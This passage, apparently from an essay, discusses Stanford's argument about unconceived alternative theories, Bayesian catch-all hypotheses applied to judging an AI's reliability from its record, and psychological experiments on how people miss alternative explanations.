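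Stanford describes the underlying disagreement with two terms from an old dispute in geology. As Muntean explains, catastrophists about science think the biggest changes in theory are mostly over, while uniformitarians expect scientists to keep overturning fundamental theories at about the rate they did in the past. In *Catastrophism, Uniformitarianism, and a Scientific Realism Debate That Makes a Difference*, Stanford argues that a person's view on this should affect how much they worry about conservative science. Someone who thinks today's theories are basically right can be content with a system that fills in the details, but someone who expects further upheavals should want funders to support more unorthodox work.

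### When the absence of rivals is evidence

Dellsén asks when failure to find a rival theory is good evidence that none exists. A lack of pink elephant sightings, for example, is stronger evidence that there are none if people have searched for them. The answer depends on how common rivals are to begin with and how likely scientists are to find one if it exists.

Take a group of theories. Let p be the share of them that have no serious rival equally well supported by present evidence. Among those that do have such a rival, let s be the share for which scientists have found one. Then, among the theories with no known rival, the share that really have none is

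1 / [1 + (1 − s)(1/p − 1)].

In Dellsén's example, p is 0.2 and s is 0.9. Out of 1,000 theories, 200 have no rival and 800 have one. Scientists have found rivals to 720 of the 800, leaving 80 with an unknown rival. So 280 theories have no known rival, and 200 of these, or 71%, have no rival at all. Even someone who thinks most theories have rivals can therefore trust most theories with no known rival, provided that scientists usually find the rivals that exist. If scientists found only half of them, the share would drop to 33%.

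Nobody can measure s directly. Dellsén suggests judging whether it is high or low by looking at how hard the subject is to think about, how open scientists are to new approaches, how large and skilled their community is, and how long they have had the theory. He thinks many of today's theories do better on the last two than the theories on Stanford's list. In 1818, Augustin-Jean Fresnel proposed that light is a wave in a material medium, the ether. His theory went less than four decades without a rival, until James Clerk Maxwell produced another account of the medium in 1855. Physicists have had the photon theory of light since 1905, and there are far more physicists now than there were then.

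Research on heredity offers a similar comparison. The biologist Ernst Mayr wrote that many branches of nineteenth-century biology had only one specialist at a time. Britain had no genetics society until 1919. Darwin's, Galton's and Weismann's theories of heredity were all proposed and abandoned within about three decades, but biologists have accepted some version of Mendel's genetics for over a century.

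Dellsén sees no reason to think that scientists have become more dogmatic. In a 2002 survey, about 90% of scientists believed that they should consider all new ideas, including ones that contradict their own work. This result is weak evidence against Stanford's argument, because a reviewer can sincerely hold that belief and still turn down an unorthodox proposal.

Newton's mechanics is an awkward case for Dellsén, since a fairly large community had accepted it for a long time and it still had a rival that nobody had conceived. He replies that such cases are rare and that a high s was never meant as a guarantee. But until somebody finds the rival, such a theory looks exactly like one with no undiscovered rival. Realists therefore also have a sampling problem, and the small number of known exceptions gives them limited reassurance.

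Dellsén also claims only that s is higher than it used to be. If p stays at 0.2 and s rises from 0.3 to 0.5, the share of theories with no known rival that really have none rises from 26% to 33%. Most of these theories would still have a rival that nobody had found. Dellsén accepts that he has only weakened Stanford's induction. He thinks the positive case for believing a theory has to come from the scientific evidence for that theory.

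### Who has to produce the evidence

Kitcher's demand that doubters produce a rival has some force, because serious rivals are hard to find. Dellsén notes that scientists often struggle to come up with even one theory that fits the evidence. Sample (2015), in *Stanford's Unconceived Alternatives from the Perspective of Epistemic Obligations*, says it is difficult to think of an alternative to the germ theory of disease, or to the hypothesis that a virus causes influenza.

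But if Stanford is right, it makes no sense to ask him for an example of an unconceived alternative, since nobody can describe a theory that nobody has conceived. He offers the record of past failures instead. A fire insurer can be confident that some houses will burn down this year without knowing which ones. However, the insurer also has records of houses that didn't burn, while Stanford has no comparable record of theories without unconceived alternatives, so the sampling objection weakens this reply too.

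A defender of Stanford could argue that the case doesn't need a failure rate. Even if a scientific community eventually finds all the serious alternatives, its members won't know when they have done so, and perhaps they should therefore never trust an inference by elimination. Ruhmkorff answers with the example of an investment manager who has run 999 successful portfolios and one failure. Her clients can't know that theirs won't be the next failure, but they would be foolish not to trust her. Whether to trust a process depends on how often it fails, and nobody knows how often inference by elimination fails in science.

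Ruhmkorff concludes that Stanford hasn't given us a positive reason to distrust today's theories, but he doesn't think this settles the matter in favour of realism. Anyone who comes to fully believe a theory by eliminating its competitors needs some reason to think no serious ones are left, and realists haven't supplied one.

Knowing why past scientists missed alternatives would help. Sample complains that Stanford never explains why Darwin failed to think of a common-cause theory. If the reason was some personal bias, his failure is weak evidence about anyone else. Stanford replies that today's scientists must have limitations of their own, whatever they are. This is surely true, but it doesn't establish how many theories those limitations cause them to miss.

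In a later paper, *Unconceived alternatives and the cathedral problem*, Ruhmkorff points to a more promising method. John Ioannidis identified features of medical research, such as small samples and publication bias, that explain why so many published findings turn out to be wrong. Researchers could similarly look for conditions that accompanied past failures of imagination, then check which fields still have them. According to Ruhmkorff, the only such condition Stanford has clearly identified is that the scientists are human.

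A realist can also accept that today's theories have unconceived alternatives and still believe parts of them. In *What you don’t know can’t hurt you*, Chakravartty (2007) argues that some well-confirmed properties survive when theories change. Physicists from Thomson to Bohr had very different theories of the electron but all believed it has negative charge. Stanford objects that people can only pick out the surviving parts afterwards. In response, Chakravartty proposes believing in the properties that scientists understand well enough to manipulate in detail.

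### The cathedral problem

The philosopher Karl Popper compared scientists to masons working on a cathedral. The masons who begin one don't live to see it finished, and Ruhmkorff thinks scientists may likewise not live to see important evidence about their theories. If a theory survives for centuries while people try hard to replace it, that would be good evidence that it has no serious rivals, but the scientists who first accepted it would be long dead. Ruhmkorff calls the question of what scientists should believe in the meantime the cathedral problem.

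On Stanford's view, scientists should not go beyond the evidence they have, so they should use a theory without believing it. Ruhmkorff tentatively argues that they may reasonably be more optimistic or more pessimistic than that, partly because an obligation to disbelieve could harm science. It takes effort to work with a theory all day while reminding oneself that it is probably false. Some people become scientists to find out what the world is like, and they might work less hard on a theory they expected somebody to replace. Scientists who keep solving problems with a theory also tend to start believing it, and resisting this would take attention away from their research.

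Anyone who followed Stanford's advice would also have to work out which theories to disbelieve. The advice applies only where people can't expect to have thought of all the serious alternatives, but his own historical examples suggest that scientists are bad at recognizing when this is so. Writing down every logical possibility doesn't always help, because the possibilities can be too general. Researchers on human origins once debated whether modern humans evolved in Africa alone or in several regions. As genetic data came in, they had to compare a range of theories with different amounts of interbreeding, which those two options didn't distinguish.

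Disbelief has an advantage too, since scientists who doubt a theory will probably look harder for alternatives. Ruhmkorff thinks science would get this benefit anyway if some scientists chose to doubt.

Ruhmkorff has no data on the harms, and he calls for research on how doubt affects scientists' work. People can use some theories effectively without believing them. Navigators, for instance, calculate as if the earth stood still. Ruhmkorff replies that navigators already know this is false and don't have to wonder about it, whereas scientists are trying to find out what is true. Even if he is right about the harms, they give scientists a practical reason to believe their theories but don't make those theories any more likely to be true, which is what matters to someone who has to rely on one.

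Several of these replies depend on facts about scientific communities. Forber and Godfrey-Smith rely on there being many people who think at least somewhat independently and have a reason to look for alternatives. Dellsén's argument requires a large community that has had a theory for a long time, and the cathedral problem only arises if later generations will keep testing what this one believes. These conditions may not hold elsewhere, for example among people judging a new AI system. Ruhmkorff's sampling objection and Kitcher's demand for a rival don't depend on any of them.

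## How much probability to reserve for explanations nobody has thought of

Neither Stanford nor his critics have shown how common unconceived alternatives are. People deciding now whether to act on an AI's unchecked answer still need to give some probability to the catch-all hypothesis that none of the explanations on their list is true. They can then use Bayes' theorem to work out how the AI's record should change that probability.

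### Bayes' theorem with a catch-all

Suppose the evaluators have listed two explanations of the AI's success. R is general reliability, and S is a shortcut they know about, such as having seen the answers during training. K is the catch-all. E is the AI's record, including its high score on questions that the evaluators wrote after its training had ended. Then

P(R | E) = P(E | R) P(R) / [P(E | R) P(R) + P(E | S) P(S) + P(E | K) P(K)].

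To take invented numbers, suppose that before seeing the record the evaluators give R a probability of 0.6, S 0.3 and K 0.1. A reliable AI would probably do this well, so P(E | R) is 0.9. An AI that had memorized answers would rarely do well on new questions, so P(E | S) is 0.05. If c stands for P(E | K),

P(R | E) = 0.54 / (0.54 + 0.015 + 0.1c).

The evaluators can work out what memorization predicts, but they can't calculate c. Like the chance that an inaccurate system succeeds, c is an average over many possible explanations, but nobody has thought of any of the explanations that c covers.

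| c | Reliability | Known shortcut | Catch-all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97.3% | 2.7% | 0% |
| 0.45 | 90.0% | 2.5% | 7.5% |
| 0.9 | 83.7% | 2.3% | 14.0% |
| 1 | 82.4% | 2.3% | 15.3% |

The value of c could be fairly close to 0.9, even though most ways of building an AI would produce one that answers badly. Developers train their systems to give answers that people judge correct, and they don't release the ones that fail. This removes many of the unknown explanations that would predict a bad record.

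### Why more checks may not help

If c is 0.9, the odds of reliability against the catch-all are 0.54 to 0.09, or 6 to 1, the same as before the evaluators saw the record. If each further correct answer is also as likely under the catch-all as under reliability, correct answers leave these odds unchanged. Further checks can rule out the known shortcut, but even 10,000 more correct answers can't raise the probability of reliability above 6/7, or 85.7%.

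This assumes that every unknown explanation predicts the checks perfectly, which is pessimistic. Perhaps only a tenth of the catch-all's probability belongs to explanations that do. Further checks would then eventually rule out the others, raising the odds to 0.6 to 0.01, or 60 to 1, and the ceiling to 98.4%. So the ceiling depends on how much probability the evaluators initially gave to unknown explanations that fit every check. If the New Induction is sound, it is a reason to make that probability larger, but it doesn't supply a number.

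The ceiling matters for action. Suppose that the unchecked claims are true if the AI is reliable and false if the catch-all is true. If relying on a claim gains G when it is true and loses L when it is false, then at the ceiling the expected result is

(6/7)G − (1/7)L,

which is positive only if L is less than six times G. A manufacturer might consider switching to an alloy that the AI recommends, which would save £1 million if the AI is right. If a failure would cost £5 million, the switch is worth about £143,000 on average. If a failure would cost £20 million, the manufacturer should expect to lose £2 million, and more checks of the same kind won't change that.

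Some unknown explanations would be harmless, though, like the AI that copies from a reference work that covers every question correctly. If such explanations made up half of the catch-all's probability, the odds that the claim is true would be 13 to 1, and relying on it would be worthwhile as long as the loss was less than thirteen times the gain.

### Should the catch-all have a number?

A hypothesis that starts with a probability of zero stays at zero whatever the evidence, so someone who divides all the probability among the listed explanations can never come to believe an unlisted one. In 1970 the philosopher Abner Shimony suggested adding a catch-all hypothesis for the unlisted explanations so that scientists could keep an open mind, but he advised against giving it a numerical prior (Wenmackers and Romeijn, 2016, *New Theory about Old Evidence*).

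John Earman, another philosopher of science, described in 1992 how a catch-all could supply the probability for new theories. When somebody thinks of a new explanation, it is "shaven off" from the catch-all and takes some of its prior, while the older explanations keep theirs. If the evaluators give a new explanation 0.04, the catch-all drops to 0.06 and reliability stays at 0.6.

Earman wasn't satisfied with this, because later theories get smaller and smaller shares. If each new explanation takes half of what remains of the 0.1, the fifth starts at about 0.003. Scientists could then have too little probability left for a theory that deserved serious attention, because they thought of it late. Earman also doubted that the procedure describes scientific revolutions, in which the new theory is radically unlike anything before it.

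Wesley Salmon proposed in 1990 that scientists should avoid the problem by comparing only the hypotheses they have. In the example,

P(R | E) / P(S | E) = 0.54 / 0.015 = 36,

and c has dropped out. This is often all a scientist needs in order to choose which of two theories to work on. It isn't enough for someone deciding whether to rely on the AI, because the ratio would be the same if the catch-all had started at 99%. Reliability would still be 36 times as probable as the shortcut, but with c at 0.9 its own probability would be under 1%.

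### The best of a bad lot

Van Fraassen objected in 1989 that the best explanation on people's list may be the best of a bad lot, and that they may have no reason to think the list includes the true one.

Dellsén's *Reactionary Responses to the Bad Lot Objection* adapts an example from van Fraassen. Someone hears scratching in the wall and the patter of little feet, and finds their cheese gone. They can think of three explanations: an elaborate prank, a hallucination combined with memory loss, and cheese that has come to life. The prank is the best of these, but it is still very unlikely, because the likely explanation is a mouse, which they haven't thought of.

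Peter Lipton, a leading defender of inference to the best explanation, replied that people can always compare a hypothesis with its own negation. One of the two must be true, so the list is complete. Dellsén answers with the example of someone who comes home to a broken lock and missing valuables. A break-in would explain both facts, and the hypothesis that there was no break-in explains neither, so the comparison automatically favors a break-in, as it would nearly any other hypothesis that explains the facts. "The AI is not reliable" has the same defect. It completes the list, but an evaluator can't tell how well it accounts for the record without considering particular ways an AI could be unreliable.

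Lipton also suggested comparing a hypothesis with its negation indirectly. If a more detailed hypothesis, such as a break-in at three o'clock, ranks above "no break-in", then the plain break-in hypothesis must too. But Dellsén points out that people who can't compare a break-in with "no break-in" won't find the comparison any easier after adding a time.

In another reply, Lipton argued that van Fraassen's position is inconsistent. Van Fraassen allows that scientists are good at ranking the theories they have. To rank them, scientists rely on background theories, which they reached earlier in the same way, by thinking up theories and ranking them. If those background theories were badly wrong, the rankings would be unreliable. Lipton concluded that scientists who rank theories well must also be good at thinking up theories that are roughly true.

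Dellsén objects that "ranking well" can mean putting the theory with more evidence first or putting the theory closer to the truth first. When Alfred Wegener proposed in the early twentieth century that continents drift, the available evidence arguably favoured the view that they stay put, so geologists who preferred fixed continents ranked the theories well by the evidence but not by the truth. Van Fraassen allows only that scientists rank well by the evidence, which they can do even if their background theories are false. Dellsén seems right. A group of evaluators could likewise be poor at thinking of new explanations even if they are excellent at weighing the ones they are given.

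Jonah Schupbach defends inference to the best explanation differently, arguing that any form of inference gives bad results from bad material, so a bad list of hypotheses is the fault of whoever drew it up. Dellsén replies that the person with the missing cheese starts from true premises, since they did hear scratching and the prank really is the best explanation on their list. The inference takes them from these truths to an improbable conclusion, which a good form of inference shouldn't do. Schupbach sometimes seems to judge the inference on the assumption that the list contains a true hypothesis. Dellsén notes that, by this standard, it would also be reasonable to believe the latest proposal of somebody whose earlier proposals were all false.

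Alan Musgrave proposed that people should accept the best explanation only if it is also good enough, but according to Dellsén nobody has worked out what "good enough" means. Dellsén prefers a weaker conclusion, that people should adopt the best available explanation as a working hypothesis to guide further investigation, without having to believe it. This is sensible advice for evaluators planning their next test, but the manufacturer still needs to know how likely the alloy is to fail.

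Woodward (2024), in *The Place of Explanation in Scientific Inquiry*, argues that how well a hypothesis would explain the facts is no evidence that it is true, and that scientists instead rely on eliminating alternatives. When J. J. Thomson concluded that cathode rays are negatively charged particles, he wrote that he could "see no escape from the conclusion". Woodward takes this to mean that Thomson thought it was the only explanation left. Elimination assumes that an explanation of the relevant sort exists, which Woodward calls crucial and possibly mistaken. If Woodward is right, evaluators can't justify reserving only a little probability for explanations nobody has thought of by pointing out how well reliability would explain the AI's record.

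### Open-minded Bayesianism

Wenmackers and Romeijn developed Shimony's idea into a method they call open-minded Bayesianism. It also addresses a problem Clark Glymour raised in 1980. In standard Bayesian reasoning, people update their probabilities on a piece of evidence once, when they learn it, so it can't support a theory invented later. Yet scientists often count old evidence in favour of new theories, and they seem right to do so.

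Wenmackers and Romeijn illustrate this with a food inspector who tests restaurant dishes for *Salmonella*. She assumes that each dish has a 1% chance of infection if the kitchen takes the proper precautions and a 20% chance if it doesn't. All five dishes she tests come out positive. The probability of five positives is 0.01^5, or one in 10 billion, for a careful kitchen and 0.2^5, or about one in 3,000, for a careless one. If she started with equal probabilities, a careless kitchen is now more than three million times as probable as a careful one. Then she realizes that her test strips may be contaminated, in which case they would all show positive whatever was in the food.

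On the standard account, she had given contaminated strips a probability of zero, and she can't raise it. Wenmackers and Romeijn let her give the new hypothesis a prior as if she had considered it from the start. She takes this prior from the catch-all and keeps the ratios between the old hypotheses the same. Contaminated strips would certainly give five positive results. If all three hypotheses start out equally probable, those results make contamination 1/0.2^5, or 3,125, times as probable as a careless kitchen, even though she thought of contamination only after seeing them.

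Wenmackers and Romeijn never assign a numerical probability to the catch-all hypothesis. While the list of hypotheses stays the same, the inspector in their example makes all her calculations on the supposition that one of them is true. She includes the catch-all only when she adds a hypothesis to the list, and even then she leaves its prior and the probability it gives to the evidence as unknowns. Wenmackers and Romeijn accept that she can therefore conclude only what to believe if the truth is on her list.

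In the AI example, this method gives reliability a probability of 97.3%, the same as if c were 0. This figure is conditional on either reliability or the known shortcut being the true explanation. Suppose somebody then suggests that the AI can only rework what people already know. The evaluators give this new explanation a tenth of the prior probability, divide the rest between reliability and the shortcut in the old ratio of 2 to 1, and decide that the new explanation predicts the record as well as reliability does. The probability of reliability drops to 83.7%, although nobody has made a new observation. An evaluator who reported 97.3% without stating the condition would have been overconfident.

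The inspector had a reason to look for another explanation, because five positives out of five were very improbable even for a careless kitchen. The AI's record gives the evaluators no such reason to add to their list of explanations, since it is what they would expect from a reliable AI.

People who invent hypotheses after seeing the evidence can also make them fit too well. If the true hypothesis is on a standard Bayesian's list, their predictions are guaranteed to eventually match its predictions. *On the truth-convergence of open-minded Bayesianism* (2021) proves that Wenmackers and Romeijn's method loses this guarantee, because people could keep adding false hypotheses tailored to the data so far. The paper restores a version of the guarantee by preventing a new hypothesis from gaining support from old data. Under that rule, the inspector's five results would not support contamination,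 and she would have to test more dishes. That seems too strict in her case, because contamination is a simple idea that she didn't have to adjust to fit the results, but the rule is a sensible precaution against elaborate explanations of an AI's past scores.

### Growing awareness

In 2013 the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule called reverse Bayesianism for decision-makers who become aware of new possibilities. As in Wenmackers and Romeijn's method, the probabilities of the old possibilities shrink in proportion to make room for the new one, so their ratios don't change. If evaluators who had assigned 97.3% to reliability and 2.7% to the shortcut then assign 20% to a new explanation, the old figures fall to about 77.8% and 2.2%.

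The rule is reasonable unless the new possibility changes how the old ones compare. Suppose somebody points out that the colleague who wrote the fresh questions may have copied them from an old exam, which the evaluators hadn't considered. Memorization then becomes much more plausible relative to reliability, so the evaluators should change the ratio between the two as well as make room for the new possibility.

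Karni and Vierø later extended their theory to people who expect to discover things they can't yet imagine. In principle, these people's choices reveal how probable they think such a discovery is and how good or bad they expect it to be. For example, the price the manufacturer would pay for insurance against "anything we haven't thought of" is some evidence of how much probability it gives its catch-all. But that price only shows how worried the manufacturer is, and it could be far too worried or not worried enough.

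### When a failed search is evidence

Evaluators could try to shrink the catch-all by looking for other explanations and failing to find any. Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger (2014), in *The No Alternatives Argument*, prove that such a failure can support a theory. They were thinking partly of string theory, which physicists can't yet test directly. Some physicists trust it because a long search has found no other theory that does the same job. Similar trust in the Higgs mechanism, which accounts for the masses of elementary particles, turned out to be right. Particle physicists had believed since the 1980s that nothing else could account for their data, and in 2012 experimenters found the Higgs particle.

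Let T be the hypothesis that a theory is empirically adequate, meaning that it agrees with all past and future observations. Let F be the proposition that scientists have looked for an alternative and failed to find one. Nobody knows how many alternatives there are, so let y_k be the probability that there are exactly k. Let t_k and f_k be the probabilities of T and F given that there are exactly k alternatives.

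Dawid and colleagues assume that F is relevant to T only through the number of alternatives. If scientists already knew that there were exactly three, their failure to find one would tell them nothing more about whether the theory is adequate. Therefore

P(T and F) = Σ y_k t_k f_k.

The separate probabilities are P(T) = Σ y_k t_k and P(F) = Σ y_k f_k. Subtracting their product and rearranging gives

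P(T and F) − P(T)P(F) = ½ Σ_i Σ_k y_i y_k (t_i − t_k)(f_i − f_k).

More alternatives never make it more likely that scientists have already picked an adequate theory or that a search will fail, so t_k and f_k never increase with k. The two brackets therefore can't have opposite signs, so no term in the sum is negative. The sum is positive if, for some pair of values of k that scientists consider possible, both t_k and f_k are lower at the larger value. Dividing by P(F) then gives P(T | F) > P(T), so the failed search has made the theory more probable.

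The proof still works if there may be infinitely many alternatives, provided that this isn't certain. A person can be 99% sure that there are very few alternatives and still have an infinite expected number, if the remaining 1% is spread over larger and larger numbers with probabilities that shrink slowly enough. So an evaluator deciding whether to worry should ask how probable it is that any serious alternatives exist, not how many to expect.

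### When the problem is too hard for the searchers

Scientists might fail to find an alternative to a theory because none exists or because the problem is too hard for them. Dawid and colleagues include difficulty in their model and show that a failed search tends to support the hypothesis that the problem is hard, and may support it more than it supports the theory. They conclude that a failed search is weak evidence for the theory unless scientists have some reason to think the problem was within their ability.

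Suppose the evaluators have reached the ceiling, with odds of 6 to 1, and search for a better explanation. Let s be their chance of finding a missing explanation. Dellsén's formula for theories with no known rival gives odds of 6 to (1 − s) after a failed search.

- Weak searchers have a 5% chance of finding it. After they fail, the odds are 6 to 0.95, and the probability of reliability rises from 85.7% to 86.3%.
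- Strong searchers have a 90% chance. After they fail, the odds are 6 to 0.1, and the probability rises to 98.4%.

After a strong search, relying on an unchecked claim is worthwhile if the loss from being wrong is less than 60 times the gain from being right, but after a weak search the limit is only about 6.3 times the gain.

Evaluators usually won't know how good they are at searching. Suppose they think their chance of finding a missing explanation, if there is one, is equally likely to be 90% or 5%. One failed search raises the probability of reliability to 92.0%, but a second search of the same kind raises it only to 92.9%. If an explanation is missing, the first failure has already made it 90% likely to be one they are bad at finding, so repeating the search does little. They would do better to bring in people who think differently, or to find out how much their searches usually miss.

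Dawid and colleagues suggest that scientists could estimate the number of alternatives to a theory from the track record of similar theories. If many theories in a research programme have made correct predictions, they probably had few alternatives, and the next theory may have few too. Stanford draws the opposite conclusion from the history of fundamental theories. Who is right may depend on which past theories count as similar.

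Critics also question the model's assumption that the number of alternatives is independent of how hard the problem is, since a problem might be hard because it has very few solutions. *A note on "The no alternatives argument"* (2014) proves a more general version of the theorem without this assumption. Van Basshuysen (2015), in *Dawid et al.’s [2015] no alternatives argument* objects that the proof can't persuade an empiricist who doubts that anything but observations of a theory's subject matter can support it, because only someone who already accepts other kinds of support would accept the premises.

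A bigger limitation for people judging an AI is that Dawid and colleagues treat two theories as the same if they make the same predictions. If nobody can ever check the 100 remaining answers, "the AI is reliable" and "the AI is right only where people can check" predict the same observations. They therefore count as one theory, and a successful no-alternatives argument would support both equally. The argument helps only with claims that somebody could eventually check. The calculation with s avoids this restriction because it concerns the chance of thinking of the true explanation. However, evaluators must then estimate s for explanations that no observation could confirm.

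### Leaving the catch-all out of a real model

Researchers who build probabilistic models face the same choice about missing theories. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (Shiller, Duffy and colleagues, 2026) estimates how strongly the evidence supports consciousness in AI systems and animals. Since experts disagree about what consciousness is, the model uses 13 "stances", which include scientific theories and looser views such as judging a system by its similarity to living things. Experts estimate whether a system has each of about 200 properties, and the model calculates the probability of consciousness under each stance. It then averages these probabilities, giving more weight to stances that experts find plausible. In the results, the evidence is against consciousness in the language models of 2024, though not decisively.

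The average assumes that the 13 stances cover every possibility, which Shiller and colleagues acknowledge is not the case. They considered adding an "Unknown Theory X" but didn't, because they didn't know what prior to give it or what it would predict about any system. These are the two unknowns in the catch-all calculation, P(K) and c. They advise caution about the model's final probabilities, which reflect only the current set of theories. Like the 97.3% for reliability, these probabilities are best read as conditional on the list.

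Leaving out unknown theories could change the estimate substantially. Suppose the listed stances gave a system an average probability of 10% of being conscious, and unknown theories deserved 20% of the weight. The overall probability could then range from 8%, if the unknown theories all ruled out consciousness, to 28%, if they all implied it. A range is less convenient than a single number, but it shows decision-makers how much the estimate depends on the missing theories.

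Shiller and colleagues think leaving out unknown theories matters less than it seems to, because a broad stance can stand in for many of them. For instance, if nobody knows which biological process produces consciousness, overall similarity to conscious animals may be the best available sign of consciousness. This is reasonable for undiscovered theories that resemble the listed ones, but it doesn't help with theories that imply overall similarity is a poor guide.

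They also mention that the model could generate a new Theory X on each run by picking some of its 20 general features at random and giving each a random weight. This would produce a definite value for what the unknown theory predicts. But every theory generated this way would only recombine features the researchers had already thought of, and the true theory might depend on something that isn't among the 20.

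## How people miss alternative explanations: experiments and cases

The probability that evaluators should reserve for unlisted explanations depends partly on how much people tend to leave out. Psychologists have measured this since the 1970s, mostly with ordinary problems such as a car that won't start, because experimenters can work out roughly what a complete list of explanations would contain.

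### A list with branches missing

Engineers use a diagram called a fault tree to sort the things that could go wrong with a system into branches. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) used one for a car that fails to start. It had branches for the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition system, other engine problems and vandalism, plus a last branch for "all other problems". Participants imagined 100 cases of a car not starting and estimated how many belonged to each branch.

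Other participants saw the same fault tree of reasons a car won't start, but with three branches removed. The missing problems still stop cars from starting, so participants should have counted those cases under "all other problems", but they counted less than half of them there.

| Participants | Branches removed | Share that "all other problems" should have received | Share it received |
|---|---|---|---|
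| Students | Starting system, ignition, vandalism | 47% | 14% |
| Students | Battery, fuel, other engine problems | 61% | 23% |
| Experienced garage mechanics | Three branches | 44% | 22% |

Students who saw the full tree gave the last branch 8%. When the tree omitted the battery and the fuel system, two of the most obvious reasons for a car not to start, students gave the last branch only 23% and spread the rest of the omitted cases over the branches they could see. The mechanics did better, but they still gave the last branch only half of what it should have received.

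The experiment shows that people's estimates depend heavily on which causes they are shown. Participants also gave a cause more cases when the tree split it into two branches. The experiment doesn't show how often cars fail for each cause, because the shares that the last branch should have received come from the estimates of people who saw the full tree, and nobody compared those estimates with repair records.

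*Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (Russo and Kolzow, 1994) tested three possible reasons for the effect: people may be unable to think of the missing causes, may be unsure what "all other problems" covers, or may trust the experimenters to have listed everything important. Such trust would often be sensible, for example when using a repair manual. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* later reported an experiment in which people who knew more about the subject were more accurate and less biased, but they too failed to adjust completely for the missing branches. This agrees with the mechanics' results.

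An evaluator who works from a developer's list of the ways an AI could fail is in much the same position as someone looking at a shortened fault tree. In the worked example with Bayes' theorem, the evaluators gave the catch-all a prior probability of 0.1, and further correct answers could never raise the probability of reliability above 85.7%. If they had underestimated the catch-all by half, as the mechanics did, its prior should have been 0.2, which would lower the ceiling to 72.7%. If they were as far off as the first group of students, the ceiling would be about 57%. Nobody knows whether the errors people made with car repairs carry over to AI, but errors of that size would matter a great deal.

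### Short lists that look complete

In a three-year project for the US Navy, researchers at the University of Oklahoma studied what happens when people have to write their own list instead of receiving one, as participants did in the fault-tree experiments. *Hypothesis Generation* (Gettys, Manning and colleagues, 1980) describes the results.

In one experiment, the researchers picked the three most plausible hypotheses for each problem as the minimum for an adequate list. Only 20% of participants thought of all three, half thought of two, and 92% thought of at least one.

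These minimum lists depended on the researchers' own judgement, so they looked for a problem with objective answers. Participants saw one or more courses that a student had taken and listed the subjects the student might be majoring in. The researchers could use the university's 166,858 enrolment records to calculate how probable each major was given those courses, and therefore how likely a participant's list was to contain the true major.

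One experiment compared students with professional curriculum advisers, whose job was to help students choose courses. The researchers told everyone to ignore majors with a probability below 2%, so a perfect list would have contained the true major 89% of the time. The students' lists contained it 48% of the time and the advisers' lists 51%. The difference between the groups was statistically reliable but very small compared with what both groups missed.

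Mehle (1980), in *Hypothesis generation in an automobile malfunction inference task*, compared expert mechanics from the university's motor pool with students who knew something about cars. Both groups read descriptions of faulty cars and thought aloud about what might be wrong. The experts named an average of 3.36 causes per problem, and the students named 3.43. When Mehle pooled everyone's suggestions and discarded the illogical ones, 17.8 causes per problem remained, so a typical person had thought of about 19% of them.

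Participants also estimated the probability that the true cause was on their own list. Mehle assigned these estimates to the causes on the pooled list and added them up. The probabilities of all the possible causes should total 1, but the estimates came to 5.04. Most participants must have greatly overestimated how complete their lists were.

The 19% figure may understate how well the mechanics did. The pooled list included any logically possible cause that a participant had named, however unlikely, and Mehle couldn't tell whether people had left out the plausible ones. The Oklahoma researchers also chose tasks that students could do, so experts had little chance to use specialized knowledge. A mechanic at work can start with three causes and think of more if none of them is right.

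But mechanics know they need more ideas only because the car still won't start. In an earlier study by Gettys and Fisher (1979), people came up with new hypotheses mostly when they saw data that contradicted the ones they already had. They also tended to add a hypothesis only if it could compete with the best one so far. Gettys and Fisher described this as a search for leading contenders rather than for a complete list. If an AI keeps giving correct answers, its evaluators never see the kind of contradictory data that made these participants search again.

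The Oklahoma researchers then investigated why short lists look complete. They suspected that people judge the probability of the catch-all by the examples they can think of, so when few come to mind, the catch-all seems improbable and the listed hypotheses almost certain. To test this, they asked one group to name some unlisted majors before judging, and showed another group examples. Both groups became less overconfident, although neither had learned anything new about the student.

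This at least partly supports the first of Russo and Kolzow's three explanations. It also means that people can't easily notice the problem in themselves, because the poor recall that shortens their list also makes it look complete. In another experiment, people who had written their own lists were more overconfident than people who received one from the experimenters. Gettys and colleagues suggest that the list-writers may have used up most of their ideas and had few left for imagining what was missing.

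### Groups and inherited hypotheses

Critics of Stanford argued that a community can find theories that each of its members would miss. The Oklahoma researchers tested a small version of this by giving the same major-guessing task to individuals and to groups of four. Individuals listed the true major 33.5% of the time, and groups that discussed the problem listed it 42.7% of the time. When the researchers combined the lists of four people who had worked alone, the combined list included the true major 54.0% of the time. By this measure, a group of four in discussion did only as well as 1.8 people working separately.

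Adding more people's separate lists usually brought little further gain after 15 to 20 people. Twenty people may find nearly everything, or additional people may tend to think of the same things as the others. The participants were students at one university, and a more varied group might have kept improving for longer.

Another experiment looked at people who inherit a problem along with someone else's idea of the answer. Participants had to identify a place with unusual smells that is open only during business hours and where most people stay only a short time. Those told that it might be a bakery tended to suggest similar places, such as a restaurant or a flower shop, while those told that it might be a dump tended to suggest places such as a chemical plant or a public toilet.

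A hypothesis that fitted the usual reading of the clues had little effect on the hypotheses participants produced, because people would have read the clues that way anyway. One that fitted a less obvious reading led participants to produce many more hypotheses of that kind and fewer of the usual kind. The researchers then asked some participants to think of a hypothesis that fitted the clues "for another reason". The bias almost disappeared among those who managed it, though they may have been more inventive to begin with.

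People also tend to get the hypothesis that an AI is reliable from others, often from the company that built it. The experiment suggests that hearing this hypothesis does little extra harm, because it is the obvious explanation for a good record and evaluators would probably have thought of it first anyway.

People differed widely in how many hypotheses they produced. The best predictor was a test in which they thought of unusual uses for household objects such as coat hangers. In the second of two studies, scores on this test had a correlation of 0.51 with performance, which accounts for about a quarter of the variation. General intelligence and academic achievement were only weakly related to performance. A panel of evaluators chosen for these traits may therefore be no better than average at thinking of rival explanations.

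People can often recognize an explanation that they failed to recall. The Oklahoma researchers stored many people's associations with each course in a computer, which then suggested majors to students and advisers after they had finished their own lists. With this help, the students' lists contained the true major 57% of the time and the advisers' lists 60%. Majors that the computer had not suggested contributed less than one percentage point to these rates. A large part of the difficulty was therefore recalling the explanation. But the computer could suggest only explanations that people had supplied, so this method cannot help with an explanation that no one has ever conceived.

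### Hypotheses as a small sample

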